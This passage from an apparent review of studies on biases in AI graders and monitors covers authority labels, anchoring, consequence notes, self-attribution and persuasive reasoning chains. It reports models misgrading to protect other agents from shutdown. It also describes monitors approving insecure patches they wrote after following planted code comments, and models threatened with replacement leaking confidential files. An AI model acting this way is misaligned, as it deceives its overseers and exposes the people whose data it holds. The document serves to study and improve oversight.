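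On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the first was labelled expert and the second unknown, and 44% of the time with the labels reversed, a gap of 18 points. The gap was 7 points for human against unknown and 4 for AI against unknown. The researchers infer a ranking of expert over human over AI over unknown. They have only indirect evidence for placing expert above human, since they tested the expert label only against unknown, with GPT-4o on factual questions. The smaller gaps could be due to chance in which 100 pairs they drew, though they are all in the same direction. On the stories, the preference for human over AI was clearer, at 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. As with measures of position bias, changes in opposite directions cancel out in these gaps, so the labels may have changed more verdicts than the gaps show.

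A later version, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to six graders and to labels for date, age, education, gender and ethnicity. The preference for stories labelled human ranged from 7 to 45 points. The education label had the largest effect. Qwen3-235B preferred stories attributed to "educated" authors by 74 points. Gender and ethnicity had no consistent effect.

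The two versions differ on whether graders mention the label when they explain their choice. In 2025, not one explanation did. The 2026 version reports these rates of mention on the factual questions:

| Label | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-235B | The other four graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Date | 46% | 57% | 0% |
| Education | 58% | 76% | 2.5% to 7% |
| Ethnicity | 25% | 46% | 0% |

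The results are compatible, but the 2025 conclusion was too broad. It was based on two graders and only two types of label, source and date. In 2026, GPT-4o and an older Gemini model still almost never mentioned those labels, while Gemma and Qwen3 often mentioned the other types. Marioriyad and colleagues may also have loosened their definition of a mention, since they at first counted a label only if the grader gave it as a reason for its verdict, and later counted any explicit reference. Even Qwen3 mentioned the education label only 13% of the time on stories, where the label affected its choices most.

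Whether a grader mentions a label is also a poor guide to whether the label influenced its choices. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, yet the label shifted its choices by only 3 points. It never mentioned the author's age, which shifted them by 17. Swapping the label can therefore establish whether it affected the verdict, which reading the grader's explanations can't do.

### Citations

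Citations also appeal to authority, but their effect is less straightforward. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that pair true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Seven models responded to the claims, and an AI grader with access to the correct answers marked each response as right or wrong. The seven models weren't grading anything themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about graders.

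Fabricated citations on true claims raised every model's error rate, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. If the models had simply deferred to citations, they would have accepted more true claims and made fewer errors. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the error rates of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B by roughly 7 to 14 points. The citations probably made these three models more likely to reject any claim, whether true or false. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which a shift toward rejection can't explain.

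The prestige of the journal made no consistent difference, even though Sonnet 4.6 responded strongly to a person's rank in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. Genuine citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. But for general-knowledge claims, where fabricated citations did the most damage, the "genuine" citations came from papers on unrelated subjects, so a careful reader would have doubted them too.

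### Earlier scores

*Anchoring* is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand. In the classic demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed around 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed around 45%.

When a system revises its work until a grader passes it, the grading prompt may include an earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight graders to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt gave no history, and another described the text as a revision. A third added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. They repeated the calls for a total of 192,000 attempts, which produced 185,271 usable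 scores.

Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores when the prompt included the earlier score than when it included no history. The effect ranged from almost nothing for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1. Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The effect was weakest on code review. The large number of calls makes the averages precise for the 20 texts tested, but the graders might respond differently to other texts.

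Much of this effect may come from learning that a previous attempt failed, as with the failure note, rather than from classic anchoring, where the size of the number matters. Every earlier score was a failing one, and on one story GPT-4.1 gave 5.00 with no history and about 4.36 with an earlier score, almost regardless of whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, a lower earlier score produced a lower new one. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test high earlier scores, so their study can't show whether an earlier pass leads to a false acceptance.

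They also tested earlier labels on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes, from compliant to prohibited. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of those correctly when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. For the other 219, the researchers invented a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Because every label in the experiment was wrong, and the old classifier and GPT-4.1 without labels were each right about half the time overall, these results don't show whether passing on all the classifier's labels, right and wrong, would lower GPT-4.1's accuracy.

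A warning to disregard earlier verdicts had mixed results. On the 219 messages, it eliminated the average loss of accuracy. On the summary, it raised the score from 4.25 to 4.50 with no history and from 3.82 to 4.04 with an earlier score, so the gap between the two stayed about the same. The warning thus had a framing effect of its own, since it raised the score even when there was no earlier verdict to disregard. Asking for step-by-step analysis widened the gap by almost half.

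### When deference is right

A competent reviewer's opinion is evidence, and a grader that ignored it would be making a mistake. How far it should defer depends on how reliable the reviewer is and how much the grader has found out for itself. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose 30% of runs fail and a reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether the run failed or succeeded. Before the grader checks anything, a note that reads "failed" changes the odds of failure to

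(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 3.86

which is a probability of 79%. A grader with nothing else to go on should fail the run.

Now suppose the grader inspects the database and finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if the run succeeded as if it failed. The odds of failure drop to 0.0386, and the probability to 3.7%. The grader should pass the run, even though a reliable expert disagrees. The table shows other cases.

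| How much likelier the evidence is if the run succeeded | Probability of failure, reviewer right 90% of the time | Probability of failure, reviewer right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence either way | 79% | 98% |
| 2 times | 66% | 95% |
| 10 times | 28% | 81% |
| 100 times | 4% | 30% |

By this standard, some of the flips that Brown and colleagues count as over-trust are defensible. Whether a footnote satisfies a request for a link is a close call, and an expert's opinion could reasonably settle it. The case of the 200 customer records is different, because the grader had checked them directly and the expert had named no fault. Deferring there would make sense only if the expert were almost infallible or had seen something the grader couldn't. The calculation also assumes that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the evidence the grader finds. If both relied on the same misleading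 log file, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

The experiment makes deference look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Because each note contradicted the grader's own verdict, a note was right only when the grader had been wrong, which for Opus was 24% of the time. Few real reviewers are that bad. Opus made 287 harmful flips and 150 *helpful flips*, in which a wrong verdict became correct. Suppose instead that a share r of notes is right, regardless of whether the grader would have been, and that notes which agree with the grader change nothing. The notes then correct about 150r verdicts and spoil about 287(1 − r), so they improve accuracy if

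r > 287 / (287 + 150) = 66%

The same calculation gives 62% for GPT-OSS-120B, 57% for Qwen3-235B and 49% for Sonnet. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, Opus's accuracy would rise from 76% to about 87%, but copying the reviewer's verdict would score 90%. A grader that weighed the reviewer's notes and its own evidence properly should do better than either alone.

Other studies also find that an endorsement in the prompt raises accuracy when it is right and lowers it when it is wrong. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions followed by a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". On medical questions, a small DeepSeek model was right 54% of the time unaided, 92% when a board-certified physician endorsed the correct answer and 19% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's wrong endorsement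 lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Giving a physician more weight than a student is sensible, but the physician's wrong endorsements made the model miss most of the questions it had answered correctly unaided. The researchers read each answer from the model's probabilities without letting it reason first, which probably enlarged the effect. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reports that cues in the prompt, including appeals to authority, made models that grade code more accurate when the cues favoured the correct candidate and substantially less accurate when they didn't.

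### Four remedies and their price

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to keep the expert's note from swaying Sonnet 4.6. The first, the guard line, was one sentence in the system prompt warning that any earlier review might be unreliable and telling the grader to judge from the evidence. The second made the grader cite an observed fact for each requirement. The third gave the grader a page of advice drawn from its past mistakes. The fourth added a second pass that overturned any "fail" verdict citing no specific fault.

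| Remedy | Harmful flips (18% without a remedy) | Helpful flips (30% without a remedy) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard line | 5% | 12% |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Distilled advice | 8% | 13% |
| Review of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

None of the four remedies eliminated harmful flips. Requiring evidence barely reduced them, as one would expect if the grader already has the right evidence and overrides it. The review of "fail" verdicts can't catch a false acceptance, because it doesn't cover "pass" verdicts. The two remedies that worked best, the guard line and the distilled advice, were also the best matched to the test. The researchers wrote the guard line knowing what the note would be, and the distilled advice includes a reminder that "expert already reviewed this" is not evidence. Both might do worse against a cue that nobody had anticipated.

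Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies also suppress helpful flips. The guard line lowers the rate of helpful flips by 18 percentage points and the rate of harmful flips by 13. But Sonnet was right in about three runs out of four, so it had three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones. Per 100 runs with contradicting notes, the guard line therefore prevents about ten harmful flips and four or five helpful ones. Across the four graders, only about a third of helpful flips came from a new and decisive check. In the rest, the grader reread evidence it already had or deferred to a note that happened to be right.

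With better reviewers, the guard line instead prevents more helpful flips than harmful ones. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time, it prevents about one harmful flip and four helpful ones per 100 runs. The two are equal when the reviewer is right about 68% of the time, so a developer needs at least a rough idea of how often the notes are right before telling the grader to ignore them.

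## Statements about consequences and about who did the work

A note that the developer will shut down low-scoring models describes only what happens after the verdict, so unlike an expert's opinion, it is not evidence about the work. What happens to the model that wrote an answer has no bearing on whether the answer is safe.

Consequences do matter to whoever acts on the verdict. Suppose a reply has probability p of being harmful, a false acceptance costs A and a false alarm costs F. Flagging the reply is the better choice when the expected cost of passing it, pA, exceeds the expected cost of flagging it, (1 − p)F. That happens when

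p > F / (A + F)

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad for the developer as a false alarm, the developer should flag any reply with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Grading should be more lenient when a false alarm could shut down a good model, which raises F, and stricter when a false acceptance could send a bad model to millions of users, which raises A. A grader that treated the developer's losses as its own would shift in the same directions.

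### Retraining, shutdown and deployment

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether graders do this. They collected 1,520 responses based on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general one, MT-Bench. The responses were split equally between correct and safe answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones ("incorrect"), refusals, and openly harmful ones ("jailbroken"). On household chemicals, for example, the correct response warns readers never to store bleach and ammonia together, while the incorrect one describes what the mixture gives off but leaves out the warning.

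Three graders marked every response SAFE or UNSAFE under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the other three added two sentences headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". One version said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently removed, and the third that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

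The measure is the verdict shift, in percentage points:

ΔV = (100 / N) × Σ (vᵢ with the consequence − vᵢ at baseline)

Here vᵢ is 1 if the grader marks response i UNSAFE and 0 if SAFE, so a shift of −6 means the grader flagged six fewer responses per hundred. The table gives the HarmBench results, excluding refusals, which the graders almost never flagged.

| Grader | Responses | Flagged at baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
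|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Correct | 10.0% | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| | Incorrect | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| | Jailbroken | 96.0% | −1.3 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Correct | 9.4% | −3.4 | −3.9 | −1.3 |
| | Incorrect | 33.1% | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| | Jailbroken | 73.5% | −3.7 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Correct | 14.0% | −2.0 | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| | Incorrect | 38.7% | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
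| | Jailbroken | 86.7% | −4.7 | +2.7 | −5.3 |

Gupta and colleagues highlight a drop in DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 33.1% of the incorrect responses at baseline and 23.3% under the deployment note. In their discussion, they attribute this drop to the shutdown note, but that note lowered the figure by only 2.3 points. They had predicted that graders would be stricter under the deployment note, which also follows from the cost argument, so these graders don't seem to have been weighing costs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences has made models inclined to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important.

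Another possible explanation is that any added passage of this kind would have moved the verdicts. All three notes have the same heading and say that an evaluation is under way, which the baseline system prompt doesn't mention. The experiment didn't test a neutral passage of the same length, such as a note about where the results will be stored. The shifts also don't grow with the severity of the consequence. On HarmBench, they average −3.2 points for retraining, −2.8 for deployment and −2.0 for shutdown, the most severe of the three.

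Under the retraining note, the graders mostly changed their threshold for flagging responses. Qwen flagged fewer incorrect and fewer correct responses, and its d′ for telling the two apart went from 0.99 to 1.00. The other two graders' d′ changed by less than 0.1. Under the deployment note, DeepSeek-V3's d′ fell from 0.79 to 0.53. This could be a real loss of discrimination, but each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.2.

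### How consistent the leniency is

Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 shifts on the two safety benchmarks were zero or negative, and that this would be very unlikely if the notes had no consistent direction. Their full tables contain 46 negative shifts, 10 zeros and 16 positive ones. Counting the zeros as lenient inflates the result, because six of them come from refusals that Qwen never flagged under any prompt and couldn't have been negative. Without the zeros, 46 of 62 shifts were lenient, which would still happen only about once in 10,000 times if each shift were a separate coin toss.

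The shifts for the three notes aren't independent, because they share one baseline for each grader and type of response. If a grader flagged unusually many responses in the baseline run, all three shifts would come out negative. The pattern also depends heavily on the benchmark. On HarmBench, 30 of 36 shifts were lenient, with an average of −2.7 points. On WildGuard, 16 were lenient and 13 strict, with an average of −0.5. The paper gives average shifts of −2.6 to −3.0 for the two benchmarks combined, but its detailed tables give −1.6. For Qwen, the published averages match HarmBench alone.

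The MT-Bench results, which the count leaves out, make a general shift toward leniency harder to believe. Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 flagged fewer incorrect responses under every note, by 4 to 12.5 points, but they flagged more refusals, by up to 11.3 points. At baseline they had marked 77% and 55% of the refusals UNSAFE, although declining to answer an ordinary question isn't dangerous. The prompt never defined the two labels, and the graders apparently took UNSAFE to mean "bad". Gupta and colleagues ran significance tests on what they describe as the five largest shifts, all toward leniency, but the 11.3-point shift toward strictness is larger than four of those five.

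Some of the shifts could also be due to chance, because the study has no exact repeat of the baseline. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed when the researchers reran a grader with nothing altered. That comparison involved two closely matched models, so the rate should be lower for clear cases. DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some variation is inevitable. Suppose a rerun changes 15 of its 150 verdicts on one type of response, each equally likely to go either way. The net change then has a standard deviation of √15, about 3.9 responses or 2.6 percentage points. On that assumption, most of DeepSeek-R1's shifts are within two standard deviations of zero, but the shift of −9.8 points is well outside that range.

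The most consistent evidence comes from the two graders run at temperature zero, which flagged 4 to 7.3 points fewer of HarmBench's incorrect responses under all three notes. The notes may therefore have made these older models modestly more lenient on borderline safety cases. It is less clear whether the verdicts got worse, because the incorrect responses are ambiguous by design and a grader that passed the one about bleach wouldn't obviously be wrong.

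### Did the graders notice the stakes?

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for any mention of the consequences. They report none in 4,560 judgments and conclude that inspecting a grader's reasoning can't reveal this bias.

The search used a list of keywords, including "retrain", "permanently", "production", "consequence" and "i need to be careful". Several of these are common in discussions of harmful content, so a grader reasoning about drug production or the consequences of mixing chemicals should sometimes use them without referring to its instruction. The search found no matches in thousands of such passages, which is so unlikely that the program may have been searching empty or incomplete text. The detailed tables also cover only 3,460 of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 judgments, and most of the missing ones are from MT-Bench.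 Even a working search would miss a remark such as "this is an audit, so I'll give it the benefit of the doubt".

It would not be surprising if graders didn't mention the stakes, since Marioriyad and colleagues found that graders rarely mention source labels that change their choices. But some newer models discuss the stakes openly. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro misreport results to protect another AI agent from shutdown. In one test, the grader marks 20 of the agent's outputs, which are so bad that an honest score would fall below the shutdown threshold. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct and reasoned that this would raise the score above the threshold.

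A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five models. In the four models tested with a human colleague who would be fired for a low score, the tendency was about as strong as it was for an AI agent. The graders also had access to a record of how well they had worked with the agent, and they inflated scores more when the record was good. They therefore had more context than two added sentences would provide, but the result shows that consequences also affect grading in models from outside 2024 and 2025.

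### Reviewing work in the turn that produced it

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as its own. A developer who wants a coding agent to check its own patch can copy the patch into the user's turn of a new conversation, but it is easier to ask in the same conversation, "Now rate the correctness of the above patch". This also takes less computation, because the model can reuse what it has already computed for the earlier text.

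Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model's rating of an action changes with where the action appears, using three formats. In the baseline format, the action appears in the user's turn of a fresh conversation. In the *previous-turn* format, it appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the *same-turn* format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply. They define self-attribution bias as a more favourable rating of the same action in either of the last two formats than in the baseline.

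The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with four main sets of tasks:

- **Correctness of code.** Models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench and rated them. The benchmark's own tests determined which patches were right.
- **Risk of code.** The researchers planted comments in the program files that told the model to do something insecure, such as leaving a database open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
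- **Computer use.** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- **Leaked documents.** Models working as email assistants, under threat of replacement, could forward confidential files to outsiders, and then rated what they had done.

On the correctness task, GPT-5 separated its working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, which means the chance that a failing patch got a higher rating than a working one rose from 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively. Under the bell-curve model, d′ fell from 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7.

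The loss occurred because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, which moved the two groups closer together. The baseline of 0.99 is remarkably high for a grader that judges patches from their text, and the drop might be different on a harder set of patches.

In one of the code-risk settings, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. The most extreme individual cases came from the leaked documents, where Claude Opus 4 rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 in its own. Such reversals were rare, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce the bias. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link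 rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

### Why "you wrote this" does so little

Telling a model that it wrote a patch usually made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models the insecure patches in fresh conversations and said that the model itself had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about its author. A given model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. If models favoured patches in their own turns because they believed they had written them, telling them so should have had much the same effect.

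Other tests of explicit labels had similar results. According to the system card published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude models to grade transcripts of an agent that sometimes misbehaved. The prompt named either Claude or another company's model as the author. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism, especially when the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI graded 25 short programs and didn't score code higher when a label credited it to their own company.

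Anthropic runs this test because it relies on Claude models to review other Claude models. A smaller Claude model wrote all the transcripts so that no grader could recognise its own work. This isolates the effect of the label, but it also makes a reassuring result weak evidence about how an agent would review its own work in the same conversation.

Writing the patch isn't enough to produce the bias either. In the discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a post about the same experiments, the researchers report that models showed little leniency toward their own patches in a fresh conversation. When Khullar and colleagues placed one model's patch in another model's earlier turn, the bias often disappeared. On the coding tasks, the large effects appeared when the model had written the patch and the patch was in the model's own turn.

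This combination rules out the explanation that a follow-up question is a gentler way of asking, since a gentler question should raise the ratings of anyone's patch. It fits a form of commitment, in which a model that has produced an action continues as though the action had been reasonable. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may encourage this. Telling the model "you wrote this" in the user's turn only makes a claim about authorship, and leaves the model in the position of an outside reviewer. The experiments don't identify the mechanism, though. One reader of the post asked whether the lead-up to the patch, which is also in the conversation, might matter more than authorship.

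Conversation can also make a model more likely to give up its earlier answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) presented models with a rival answer, either as a user's objection or alongside the original in a single judging task. The models accepted the rival more readily when it came as an objection. A neutral follow-up question can therefore make a model too lenient toward its earlier work, and a critical one can make it abandon a correct answer.

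### What tests on fixed examples miss

Developers usually test a monitor on a stored set of examples with known answers, because they can reuse the set for every new version. Khullar and colleagues call this *off-policy* testing when something other than the monitor produced the examples. In *on-policy* testing, the monitor judges actions it has just taken.

The difference matters for any agent that reviews its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches placed in Sonnet's own turn, its AUROC was 0.99, matching GPT-5's own AUROC in a fresh conversation. This comparison changes both the grader and whether the grader wrote the patch, so Sonnet might just be less prone to the bias. But Khullar and colleagues also had each model rate patches by all the others, and ratings were most inflated when a model rated its own.

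Suppose a developer tests the previous-turn format on another model's patches and measures the AUROC of 0.99. On the bell-curve model, a pass mark halfway between the two groups accepts 95% of working patches and 5% of failing ones. The developer then uses the same format for live self-review, where AUROC is 0.92. If the whole drop comes from higher ratings for failing patches, the same pass mark now accepts about 37% of them, an increase the developer could not have predicted from the stored test. That assumption is a simplification, since ratings for working patches also rose a little.

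The bias can appear even with fixed examples. All 200 computer-use scenarios were prepared in advance, and the models still rated risky actions more leniently when these were presented as their own. On fixed essays about ethical questions, three models shifted in one direction and seven in the other. Most of the experiments were short, and Khullar and colleagues did not test long sessions in which a coding agent might review hours of work. The bias is easy to avoid by moving the action into a fresh context, so it is mainly a problem for systems that rely on follow-up questions, such as *confessions*, in which a model finishes a task and then reports whether it misbehaved.

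### Renaming one speaker "Me"

People often submit their own conversations for grading, so the grader may see one speaker labelled as the narrator. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton tested the effect of this label alone. They took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", both beside that editor's messages and in the list of possible answers, but left the messages unchanged. Four models, three of them small open ones, answered three questions about each conversation.

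| Question and answer counted | No "Me" | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it end in a personal attack? (Yes) | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Who made the attack? (The attacker) | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? (The attacker) | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

The label affected whom the models blamed but hardly affected whether they detected an attack. Blame for the attacker differs by 12 points between the last two columns, and the gap grew to 16.5 points when the researchers removed the attack and left only the messages leading up to it. The models also blamed the attacker less when they had correctly detected the attack. The attacker may have been provoked, so there is no official answer to whose behaviour was worse, but a username has no bearing on who deserves the blame.

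The averages combine models that responded very differently. When the attack was visible, calling the attacker "Me" lowered blame by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini is the only commercial model in the study, so the result may apply more to small models than to the ones companies now use to grade.

Farzi and colleagues also report that 40.6% of judgments that had blamed the attacker switched when the attacker became "Me" and the attack was hidden. Much of this switching is probably noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. Under the same conditions, 17.1% of correct answers about whether an attack had occurred switched, although the overall rate of "yes" answers barely changed.

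When a bystander is "Me", the models' apparent improvement at identifying the attacker comes largely from elimination. In a conversation with two speakers, a model that avoids answering "Me" can only choose the attacker. With the attack visible, accuracy rose by 13.1 points in two-person conversations and fell by 0.7 points in six-person conversations.

Farzi and colleagues interpret the avoidance as sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) provides related evidence that models agreed with a false opinion more often when it began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". But "Me" is an ambiguous answer, because a model that gives it when asked who made the attack could be accusing the user or itself. Models may also avoid the word simply because it is an odd name for a speaker. Replacing "Me" with an unfamiliar but neutral username would have tested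 this last possibility.

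## Showing the grader the reasoning behind an answer

A bare answer gives a grader little to check. Suppose a model is asked what year Toyota first came to the United States and replies "1958". A grader that doesn't know the date can only judge whether 1958 sounds right. The model's reasoning may contain a step that the grader recognises as false, or show that the model was guessing. But the reasoning is also an argument for the answer, so it may persuade a grader that would have rejected the answer alone.

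### Verdicts with and without the chain

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured both effects in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They sampled 500 questions from each of several sets, including single-fact questions (Natural Questions), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), and also used competition mathematics (MATH500). Graders judged each answer once on its own and once with the reasoning chain, the working that a model writes before it answers. Their instructions were to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, and to write nothing else.

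On Natural Questions, 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. As a grader, the same model passed 57.8% of all the answers without seeing the reasoning chain and 88.0% with it. Wrong answers made up 27.6 points of that 30.2-point increase, and right answers made up 2.6. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, which the table converts into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

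| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, no chain | Wrong answers accepted, with chain | Right answers accepted, no chain | Right answers accepted, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

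Tu and colleagues class the first three graders as weak, based on their size and their own accuracy on such questions. All seven weak graders in the study accepted more wrong answers when they saw the chain. Five of the seven also accepted more right answers, so part of the rise in wrong answers they accepted reflects a lower cut-off. But at least one of those five, GLM-4-Z1-32B, also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (its d′ fell from 1.5 to 0.9).

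The three strong graders became stricter or stayed about the same. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong graders can use the chain as evidence, because DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 76% with it and Claude's from 76% to 84%. However, more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a grader can become more accurate just by rejecting more of them. A grader that rejected everything would have scored 77%, slightly more than DeepSeek did with the chain. DeepSeek's d′ went from 1.5 to 1.4 with the chain and Claude's from 1.9 to 1.6, so neither became measurably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The wording of the instruction may have contributed to the strictness, because chains often include doubts such as "some sources might mention 1957", which give a grader a reason not to be sure even when the answer is right.

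### When strong graders are persuaded

The strong graders did much worse when they saw chains from a stronger model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o accepted 17% of its wrong answers without the chain and 87% with it, while its acceptance of right answers rose only from 94% to 97%. With the chain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted more of the wrong answers (63%, up from 12%) and fewer of the right ones (78%, down from 92%), and its d′ fell from 2.6 to 0.4. These graders had rejected most of the wrong answers without the chain, so seeing it led them to reverse correct verdicts.

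On mathematics, accuracy can overstate how much the chain helps a grader. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in grading its own GSM8K answers rose from 75% to 95% with the chain, but 94% of the answers were right, so accepting every answer would have scored 94%. The grader stopped rejecting right answers, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. The comparison is clearer on a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to competition problems, where Qwen3-14B accepted 87% of the wrong answers with the chain, up from 34% without it. The chain did help Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted 97% of right answers instead of 80%, and slightly fewer wrong ones.

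The researchers also had models judge their own answers in the same reply that gave them. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its answers in the same reply and 61.7% when it graded the same answers and reasoning in a separate request. On these factual questions, judging an answer as its author had no noticeable effect beyond that of seeing the reasoning.

### Which features of a chain matter

Tu and colleagues tested what graders respond to by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains. They didn't change the answers, 44.8% of which were right. When the statements came at the start of the chain, Qwen3-8B as a grader passed 61% of the answers, down from 91%, and GPT-4o passed 18%, down from 49%. When the statements came at the end, the pass rates fell only to 86% and 39%. Making some of the statements false usually lowered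 the pass rate further, but adding more false statements didn't lower it consistently.

The researchers take this as evidence that graders reward fluency and factual accuracy. The graders may also have treated the stray facts as a sign that the model had malfunctioned. Either way, the verdicts changed for a reason unrelated to the answer, and the stricter verdicts weren't better. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1% of answers when the statements came at the start, so it rejected nearly every right answer. Deliberately altered reasoning can also mislead graders into accepting wrong answers.

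All these graders gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, and newer models have since replaced them. The results therefore show how seeing a chain of reasoning affects a grader's verdict when the instructions don't let the grader work through that reasoning before answering.

### Asking whether the reasoning is sound

Asking a grader "Is this reasoning sound?" sets a different standard from asking "Is this answer right?", because a model can reach a right answer through a faulty argument. Tu and colleagues point out that models usually learn from rewards for the final answer, with no check on the steps. A grader asked about soundness should reject a right answer reached through faulty reasoning, but that rejection is a false alarm if the developer only wants to know whether the answer is right.

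A strong grader can apply the stricter standard to mathematics. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and scored an F1 of 0.90 against expert labels. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that were flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the grader flagged, so a high value requires few errors of either kind.

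Small graders are less promising. According to *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small graders were false acceptances. These graders also rejected some correct solutions to competition problems when the solutions used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. Asking about soundness might make such rejections more common. Tu and colleagues doubt that a grader unable to judge an answer can judge the reasoning for it, since judging the reasoning means checking many steps instead of one result.

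### Solving the problem first

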